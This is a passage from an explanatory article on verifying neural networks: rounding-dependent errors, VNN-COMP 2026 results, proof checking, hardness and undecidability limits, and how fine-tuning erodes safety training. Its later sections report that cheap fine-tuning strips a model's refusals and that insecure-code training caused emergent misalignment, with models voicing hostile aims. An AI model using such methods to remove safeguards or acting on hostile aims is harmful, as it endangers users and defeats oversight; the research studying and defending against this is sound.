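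A verifier that handles its own rounding errors correctly can still give the wrong answer about a deployed network. In exact arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1, so a verifier that places the result between 0.999 and 1.001 is correct. But the deployed computer may return 0 because of rounding. An attacker can use such differences to make a network that gives normal labels on one kind of computer and swaps them on another. Zombori and colleagues argue that verifiers should check the network as computers actually run it, in whatever order those computers add numbers.

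One remedy is to make the verifier's bounds wide enough to include the rounding errors of the deployed program. At each step, the verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, and widens both to allow for errors in the network's own arithmetic. The proof then holds only for implementations whose rounding errors fall within these bounds, so Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of verifiers state which implementations they cover. A later change of hardware could invalidate the proof, for example if the new hardware computes in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning in which 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

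*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, a verifier whose developers say it accounts for rounding. In the 2026 description, the developers limit this claim to runs on an ordinary processor. PyRAT can also run on a graphics processor, which is faster for large networks.

Another remedy is to restrict the numbers in the network. Suppose all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of 0.01. Every product, and every sum of products, is then a multiple of 0.0001. If the computer's total error in such a sum is always below 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact answer on any hardware, so the verifier and the deployed program agree. However, the network has to work well with these coarser numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the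 training and verification of such networks much less.

### When a counterexample depends on the computer

VNN-COMP's organisers have to judge the tools' answers, generally without knowing the correct ones. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second tool has to supply an input that violates the property.

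Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance when checking these inputs, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if a network's output equals its input, it is true that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could get credit for a counterexample by submitting 1.00005, which is just outside the permitted range.

In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the property with no tolerance, they accepted the counterexample and counted any tool that had claimed the property held as wrong. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had claimed a proof.

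Ladner and colleagues call this rule a "compromise". Using one fixed program makes the verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation. Two tools can still give contradictory answers and both earn full points. That is reasonable for a contest, since both tools may have worked correctly, but an engineer has to know what the machine's own computer will do.

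### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. The table gives results for the 3,373 problems in the main track of the 2026 contest. The last column counts both incorrect answers and claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
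| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The other five tools had no recorded errors. Agate is an early version of a tool by one developer, who reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted, so its 955 recorded errors are not 955 false proofs. A corrupted counterexample is much less dangerous than a false proof, because anyone who runs the network on the submitted input will discover the error.

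A false proof is harder to detect. The organisers generally learn of one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the table may miss some. Two sets of test problems address this. One consists of networks that its developer built from logic puzzles with known answers. The other includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find.

SobolBox shows that a tool can make few errors and still not be a verifier. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and usually reports that a property holds if none of these outputs violates it. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Even so, 204 of them counted as correct, and only two of the tool's results were listed as errors. A good search can usually guess correctly whether a property holds, but it doesn't cover every input.

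The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Vibecheck's record is encouraging, but as AI writes more verification software, users will have more reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the code.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can provide such evidence by writing out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. Earlier, bound propagation with one split proved that

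F(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x)

is positive for x between −1 and 1. A written proof could consist of two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and F(x) = 0.1. A violation would require 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false.
- If x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and F(x) = 0.1 + x. A violation would require 0.1 + x ≤ 0. Adding −x ≤ 0 gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range, that the formula in each case is right, and that the sum is correct. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose where to split or which inequalities to add. The checker can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

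The same approach works for larger ReLU networks, which are linear once a case fixes which neurons are on. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some sum of them with nonnegative weights gives an obviously false statement like 0.1 ≤ 0. The verifier only has to record the cases and the weights. A bug in its search can then make it fail to find a proof, but cannot make a correct checker accept a false one. However, a hard problem may need millions of cases, and the verifier has to record all of them.

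Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the contest. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), which applies a similar division of labour to control, a language model proposes certificates, and an SMT solver and Lean verify them.

If the file that describes the network and the equations omits a delay in the machine or the rounding in its computer, the checker will accept a proof that omits them too.

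### Bugs outside the verified code

Conventional software provides some evidence about how often such omissions matter. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is a distributed system, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages, and each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Many had serious consequences, such as crashing servers.

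*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* found bugs only at the boundary between the verified code and other components, according to a passage Faria (2017) quotes in an email thread. The bugs were in the specification, the auxiliary tools, or the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues, who ran the study, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

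This is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered. The study also reports a sharp contrast with unverified distributed systems, in which people had found protocol bugs. Jones (2017), replying in the same thread, objects that the fair comparison is with systems that developers checked by other methods with the same effort. The objection is sound, because proofs take a lot of skilled work that a team could put into testing instead. Evidence from C compilers is encouraging but doesn't resolve the objection. Researchers found thousands of bugs in conventional compilers and far fewer problems in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but they didn't account for differences in the amount of work behind each compiler.

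MIT's lecture notes on a study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, explain how a specification can be too weak. For example, it may not require the system to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's computer asks a server to pay £10, the server pays, and its reply gets lost. The customer's computer sends the request again, and the server pays again. If the specification requires only that the server carries out each message correctly, the proof is still valid even though the customer has paid twice.

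The shim layer and the tools can also fail in ordinary ways. A proof might assume that the disk saves either a whole record or nothing, but a power cut can leave half a record. A script that runs the verifier might treat a crash as a pass. Moon and Varshney's containment proof for AI agents similarly assumes that the agent can act only through the verified interface.

The remedies are mostly forms of testing. Engineers can run the specification on cases with known answers, which would reveal the double payment. They can also fuzz the boundary by sending it many random or malformed inputs. Proofs make this testing more efficient, because once the protocol is proved correct, engineers can focus mostly on the assumptions around it.

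Engineers can also check some assumptions while the system runs. For the earlier system ẋ = −x + d, suppose the assumptions are that |d| ≤ 0.2 and that the sensor error never exceeds 0.005. If the sensor shows 1, the model predicts 0.905 after 0.1 units of time. The disturbance can change this by at most 0.019, and the errors in the two readings can add at most 0.010. The second reading should therefore be no higher than 0.934, so a reading of 0.95 would mean that at least one assumption is false.

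A monitor can raise an alarm at that point and switch to a simpler controller or stop the machine. It can do this without identifying the cause, which might be wind, a delay or a faulty sensor. But it detects only errors large enough to show up in the readings, and the fallback has to be safe without the assumption that has just failed. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but a drone in the air needs a fallback that can land it.

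## Can proofs reach systems of present size?

The robot-arm controller that Hyperlyve certified has 256 neurons, and finding its Lyapunov function and proving it valid took 53 minutes. Language models have billions of parameters. Some researchers think the obstacle is computing time, which better methods and faster computers could reduce. Others argue that a general proof of safety for very capable systems is mathematically impossible, however fast the computer.

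### Why checking a network can take so long

A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. A verifier that checked them one at a time could have to check about 10⁷⁷ patterns for the robot arm's controller.

A better verifier can skip most patterns, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. An efficient method that worked for all of them could therefore also solve many famous problems that have no known efficient solution. One is 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

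Ladner and colleagues describe contest problems that turn 3-SAT formulas into networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v neurons. Here is one way to build such a network. Each input lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause above gets the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

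Inputs of ½ would cheat, because they set every clause neuron to zero without choosing between true and false. The second output therefore adds up

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

over all the variables. Each of these terms is zero when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Now ask a verifier to prove that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. This is true exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would be fast on all 3-SAT problems.

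Anyone can check a claimed violation quickly by running the network on the input. Finding a violation is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Proving that no violation exists is the opposite problem, which is co-NP-complete, and such a proof may have to deal with an enormous number of patterns. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying Lyapunov functions made of ReLU neurons is also co-NP-complete. They show that even checking that V is positive, which doesn't involve the machine's equations, is this hard.

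### Hard cases and ordinary cases

These results concern the hardest networks of each size. They don't imply that the networks people train are hard to verify, or even that every network built from a 3-SAT formula is. In the 2026 contest, four verifiers solved all 100 of the 3-SAT problems, which had up to 100 variables, within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per problem.

Most networks also use fewer than 2ⁿ patterns. Hyperlyve's first candidate for the two-equation example had eight neurons, which allow 256 patterns, but its lines cut the square into only 16 regions. In a plane, n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is 37 for eight lines. A single layer of 100 neurons with six inputs has at most about 1.3 billion regions, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This partly explains why verifiers do well on controllers, which often have few inputs. The limit doesn't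 help when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, because every pattern is then possible.

A small set of inputs also makes the task easier. If x is between −0.1 and 0.1, the neuron ReLU(x + 3) is always on, so the verifier doesn't have to consider the case where it is off. The difficulty also depends on how a designer writes the network. In one set of contest problems, a program rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can switch on or off. The network still computes the same function, but the same property becomes harder to prove.

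### Results from the 2026 contest

The best tool in the contest, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of the problems in the main track. The table shows its results on some of the sets, counting both proofs and valid counterexamples as solutions.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks, a form suited to fast verification | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
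| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Lyapunov function for a drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter classifier, but only two of the 13 tools proved anything about the drone's 275-parameter network. Each of the classifier's properties concerns slight changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel, while the drone's properties concern whole rings of states around the equilibrium.

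The control certificates are even more demanding, because they must hold throughout a bounded state space. Checking this is feasible with a few state variables. But a small colour image has 3,072 numbers, and dividing each number's range into only ten parts would give 10³⁰⁷² boxes, so nobody tries to cover all images this way.

Verifying even the narrow properties can take too long. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, trained six image classifiers with certified training, which is meant to make verification easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per classifier. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. Those timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time.

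One of these classifiers correctly labeled 83.54% of CIFAR-10 test images. For 66.04% of the test images, the verifier also proved that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 could not make the classifier's label wrong. The verifier timed out on another 6.58%. If all of those images were robust too, the certified share would rise to 72.62%, so most of the gap between accuracy and the certified share seems to come from images that can be changed within this limit to fool the classifier, which faster verification wouldn't fix.

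A wider network labelled slightly more images correctly, 85.37%, but its certified share was only 60.28% and its timeouts more than doubled, to 14.33%. At a radius of 8/255, the narrower network reached 57.19% ordinary accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. The task was to sort small pictures into ten categories, so a proof can take a lot of computation even when the task is far simpler than conversation.

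### Transformers

The vision transformers in the contest have fewer parameters than many of the other image classifiers, but α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of their properties. This is partly because the organisers of this set left out images that a simple method could already verify. They also had to limit the models to two or three layers and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties, but the set contains almost no properties with known counterexamples, so the contest had little chance of catching a false proof. ACT also gave incorrect results on other sets.

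Transformers are difficult to verify because of attention. To compute how much one token influences another, an attention layer multiplies two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. Fixing which neurons are on doesn't make this product linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between linear bounds, as it does for a ReLU neuron that could be on or off.

Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Then xy ≥ 0 and xy ≥ x + y − 1, and so is any mixture of the two:

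xy ≥ λ(x + y − 1), for λ between 0 and 1.

At x = y = ½ the product is 0.25, but every one of these bounds is 0. Splitting both ranges in half cuts the largest error to a quarter but leaves four boxes to check instead of one. Splitting the ranges of 20 numbers in half makes about a million boxes. The alternative is to choose λ well, much as α,β-CROWN chooses the slope α. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two families of adjustable bounds for the products in attention layers.

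The errors also pass from layer to layer. If each of 12 layers could double an error, the last bound would be 4,096 times too wide. Designers could limit how much a layer can amplify a change, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this would reduce capability too much. Such a limit prevents attention from focusing sharply on one token, and models need that focus to carry out step-by-step procedures.

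### A language model with 124 million parameters

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The property to be proved is that the model's preferred next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change by at most ε. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and calculating how all their scores respond to every input number took too much computation, so the method uses only some of the scores.

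At radius ε = 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 prompts (40%) with a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 raised the share to 54%, but tests then revealed false certificates. The tests found none with a factor of 2, which is encouraging but does not prove that the method is sound. Even if the tests would have caught every error, finding none among these 20 certificates is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%.

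The property also covers only one token after one prompt, and a change of 0.002 in these numbers is probably much too small to turn one word into another. Rephrasing a request changes them far more. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* makes the related objection that limits on how fast a model's output can change use distances between lists of numbers, while a language model's inputs are strings.

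Bound propagation normally keeps the network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds in the memory of a single graphics processor, which limits the network's size. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to divide the weights and coefficients among several processors. This makes room for larger networks, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds.

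GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. Even the 8-billion-parameter models in Shang and colleagues' safety-transfer experiments are about 65 times as large. Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026) designed ZonoGPT for bigger models, though in their title they describe it only as a step "towards" verifying large ones.

### All texts up to a given length

A useful guarantee for an assistant would have to cover all the texts that people might send it. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier which only runs the model, without looking inside it, may need to try every text. If it skips one, it cannot distinguish a safe model from one that gives the same answers to all the other texts but misbehaves on the skipped one.

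A program can explore a structure such as an automaton instead of checking a list of texts. An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads each token. If an automaton with 1,000 states represents the model and another with three represents the property, the program has to examine at most 3,000 pairs of states, however long the texts are. The proof applies to the model only if the automaton behaves as the model does, and establishing that for a large transformer would itself be a major verification task.

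### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Someone who can explain why a network works can sometimes write a much shorter proof than a general verifier, which uses no such explanation. Gross and colleagues pursued this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance* (2024), using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

Consider a small transformer that reads ten whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to report the largest. There are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. Suppose a researcher finds that the model gives larger numbers more attention and then copies whatever it attends to. The proof needs three facts about the weights:

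- Each number's attention score is at least 5 higher than that of the number below it. This takes 63 comparisons.
- When the model attends only to a number m, the output score for m beats every other output by at least 1. This takes 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons.
- No number, when attended to, can favour one output over another by more than 10. This takes 64 checks.

The largest number then receives at least 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁵), or about 94%, of the attention. The correct output leads by at least 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 10 = 0.34, so about 4,000 checks, instead of 10¹⁸ runs, are enough to prove that the model is right on every input.

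An explanation that is only roughly right weakens the proof. If the gap between attention scores is 2 instead of 5, the guaranteed share falls to about 45% and the argument fails, even if the model never makes a mistake. The method therefore requires an accurate explanation of nearly everything in the network that could affect the answer. Researchers can explain, at best, some behaviours of large language models.

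Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, has the more modest goal of checking explanations of circuits, the parts of a network that seem to carry out particular tasks. Researchers often support these explanations with examples and by switching parts off. Somani's framework turns them into claims that a solver can check, for instance that a particular connection is necessary for the task. The claims concern a finite set of inputs and a chosen set of candidate tokens. A proof of this kind can show that an explanation is right for one task, but it establishes little about what the rest of the model might do.

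### Rice's theorem

The arguments for impossibility start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose somebody had a perfect safety checker. Given any program M, they could write a second program that runs M and, if M finishes, prints instructions for making a poison. The second program is safe exactly when M never finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

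The theorem is about what programs do, not how people write them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that an algorithm can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

A verifier can still be useful if it answers "unknown" for some programs, as α,β-CROWN does when it runs out of time, or if it handles only a restricted class of programs. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the agent framework that reads only files in its workspace.

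Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens and writes at most 1,000, because someone could in principle run the model on every input. The obstacle is that there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ inputs of the full length. An agent that runs in a loop with unlimited storage is closer to the programs the theorem covers.

### Finite machines and self-modification

Undecidability might be avoidable because every real computer is finite. Gumbau Mezquita attributes this position to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for restricting AI to finite designs that always halt, so that a verifier could check them exhaustively.

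Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures. The reason is again the halting problem. A program halts exactly when some finite table records its complete run, so asking about finite tables of every size can amount to asking whether a program halts. Gumbau Mezquita grants, however, that an algorithm can decide the question for any one finite structure, although this may take far too long. That concession matters because an engineer needs to certify only one system.

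The argument is stronger for a system that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can be given lasting certification. On this account, having a second general AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the second would need a supervisor too.

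The conclusion goes further than the theorem, because the theorem covers arbitrary modifications and a designer can choose which ones to allow. The tanh model computes something different whenever θ changes, yet it stays stable after every update. A language model behind a verified framework can rewrite itself any number of times without gaining access to a forbidden file, provided it cannot alter the framework. Gumbau Mezquita would reply, correctly, that such containment sacrifices some generality. The file rule covers only one of the many things people might want from an assistant.

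### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

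In the simplest version, a system A checks whether programs always finish. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A reports that G always finishes, G runs forever; otherwise, G stops at once. If A is safe, it can't report that G always finishes, because doing so would make the report false, so G stops. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G always finishes, but A can never report it, so A isn't AGI by the definition.

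The proof is sound, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning, to finding paths through networks, and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers. But the proof shows only that a safe A must give no answer in some cases, such as a program built around A's own answer. A could still verify every drone controller that anyone wants to fly. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice, could allow a system to have all three properties.

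### Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to derive a limit from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, but a million random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. Hasan encodes a system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy.

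The theorem is that, for any sound formal theory and every large enough n, the theory cannot prove a statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the x in it. Suppose this program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 30 to specify n = 20,000. It would print x from roughly 10,030 bits, although the theory had proved that this takes more than 20,000. A sound theory cannot prove something false, so no such proof exists.

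Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about proving both that a case is compliant and that its complexity is high, and the difficulty comes entirely from proving the second. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal theory cannot prove that a string x has Kolmogorov complexity K(x) > n when n is large. A verifier doesn't need to prove that a case has high complexity to certify that it is compliant.

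Suppose the policy is that a robot's speed never exceeds 1 metre per second, and x contains a log of a million noisy speed readings. A program can confirm that every reading is within the limit. That calculation proves P(x), whether or not anyone can prove that the log is incompressible. Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof of compliance to each output is sensible, but it works only because P(x) can be proved in complex cases.

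### Designing for a short proof

As far as undecidability is concerned, these arguments therefore do not refute the reply that Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues. A designer can choose a system for which the question can be answered, much as Omohundro argued that engineers need to verify only the systems they decide to build.

But a design that always halts may still be impossible to verify in practice. The language model limited to 1,000 tokens always halts, yet a proof by exhaustive checking would take longer than the universe will last. The designer needs a structure that makes the proof short. The lattice networks in the contest have such a structure, and verifiers handled examples with up to 67 million parameters. Revay and colleagues' contracting networks and Moon and Varshney's verified agent framework also have such a structure.

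Each of these designs has a short proof because it limits either the system or what is proved about it. The lattice networks have only two inputs, contraction concerns only the gap between trajectories, and the framework's policy can refer only to typed actions. Nobody has yet found a comparable structure that allows a short proof about the meaning of what a large language model writes. The undecidability theorems don't rule one out, but the progress on image classifiers and controllers gives little reason to expect one soon.

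## Does trained behaviour hold under new conditions?

Developers have no short proof of what a language model will write, so they have to rely on training and tests. A test result describes one set of parameters (also called weights), the prompts used and the test setting. After release, customers may fine-tune the weights, strangers write the prompts, and the model works on real tasks. A trained tendency to refuse harmful requests may not survive a change in the parameters, whereas stability by construction survives any such change.

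### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, such as the Alpaca collection of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might forget their safety training, or that learning to be helpful might conflict with learning to refuse.

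*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) offers a more specific explanation. It reports that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose safety training lowers the probability that an answer to a harmful request opens in a helpful way from 90% to 0.1%, but answers that open this way still turn harmful 95% of the time. The model then gives a harmful answer to about one in 1,000 harmful requests. If later fine-tuning on helpful answers raises the probability of a helpful opening to 50%, the share of harmful answers rises to 47.5%. If safety training had also cut the 95% to 5%, the same fine-tuning would have raised the share to only 2.5%.

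Developers may be able to train safe behaviour that extends beyond the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly than standard preference optimisation, even well into an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models also keep some ability to recognise harm late in an answer. The researchers took the marker that opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through an answer. The hidden state at that marker clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones.

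### One hundred examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly harmless data can erode refusals. They used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each copy on harmless Alpaca examples, either adjusting all its parameters or using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the originals fixed. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

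| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

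The full fine-tuning took only 25 updates, with 100 examples, five passes through the data and 20 examples per update. A perfect score beforehand did not predict the result. The Llama copy with 256 extra safety examples went from 0% to 85.7% and ended up less safe than the copy without them.

Choosing the training data carefully helped only a little. One method selected the 100 examples whose updates conflicted least with safety. The Llama copies trained on them still gave unsafe answers to 53–55% of harmful requests, compared with 63–83% after training on random examples.

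Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but Llama's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The training was evidently harsh enough to damage more than refusals, and gentler training can do much less harm. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Its rate of unsafe answers rose only from 1.5% to 7.6%, although training on database queries raised it to 28.5%. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, used LoRA to train a Qwen model on 5,000 harmless news items. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.0% to 8.0% on one benchmark and fell slightly on two others. Fine-tuning therefore often weakens refusals, but not always, so a developer who fine-tunes a model has to test its refusals again.

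Refusals can also return quickly. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making the answer begin with an apology, without changing any parameters, cut the rate for one Llama copy from 59.6% to 2.1%. This suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests and had lost only the connection between recognising them and refusing. But a rate of 0% doesn't show that the repaired model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score the same.

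The evidence about where the damage occurs is weaker. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the damaged one made the preference for refusing recover by 96.9%. But the model computes the next token's scores directly from that state, so this swap would remove almost any difference between two models, wherever it arose.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues correct each training update in much the same way that Manek and Kolter correct a velocity. The program computes one gradient g from the customer's data and another gradient s from a single example of a refusal. If sᵀg is negative, an update that reduces the loss on the customer's data would increase the loss on the refusal. The program then removes the conflicting part. With only one safety direction, this would be

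g′ = g − (sᵀg / ‖s‖²)·s.

If s = (1, 0) and g = (−0.5, 1), then g′ = (0, 1). The real method removes several directions from each block of parameters, and about ten are enough.

A step along g′ can still raise the refusal loss slightly, because the loss is curved. If the loss's gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of size η raises the loss by at most Lη²‖g′‖²/2. With L = 10, η = 0.001 and ‖g′‖ = 1, the loss rises by at most 0.000005 per step, or 0.05 over 10,000 steps.

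This result resembles the proofs about disturbances, but it limits a loss rather than the model's behaviour. The model could keep a low loss on the example refusal and still comply with an unfamiliar request. The proof also covers only plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the components of each update and can therefore restore part of the direction that the program removed.

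After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave unsafe answers to 95.5% of harmful requests without the correction and 1.9% with it. When the customer's data were mathematics problems, the corrected model gave no unsafe answers and solved 84.7% of the test problems, compared with 84.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. On the harmful data, the correction preserved the safety a model already had but didn't add any. A Mistral model that complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before training complied with 24.0% after corrected training.

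Wang and colleagues instead protect the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most in answers to harmful requests, including "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's confidence in these tokens close to its original level. They trained a Qwen model on news items mixed with 10% harmful examples. On one benchmark, the model went from 7.0% to 95.0% under ordinary fine-tuning and to 13.5% with the penalty. Its accuracy on the news task was 89.9% and 89.1% respectively.

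A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can apply such methods to every customer's job, but it cannot make people who download a model's weights use them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, it began to express hostile aims in answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

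Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the influence of the insecure content from that of fine-tuning in general. They usually repeated the training with a second random seed. Each copy completed 240 neutrally worded sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The full study used more than a million responses.

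Only two of the 12 open models showed a statistically significant gap between the copies for both seeds, and three more showed one for a single seed. To see when the gap appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training, called checkpoints, and looked for the last one without a significant gap. The table shows the final gap in points and how much of the coding task the model had learned by that checkpoint.

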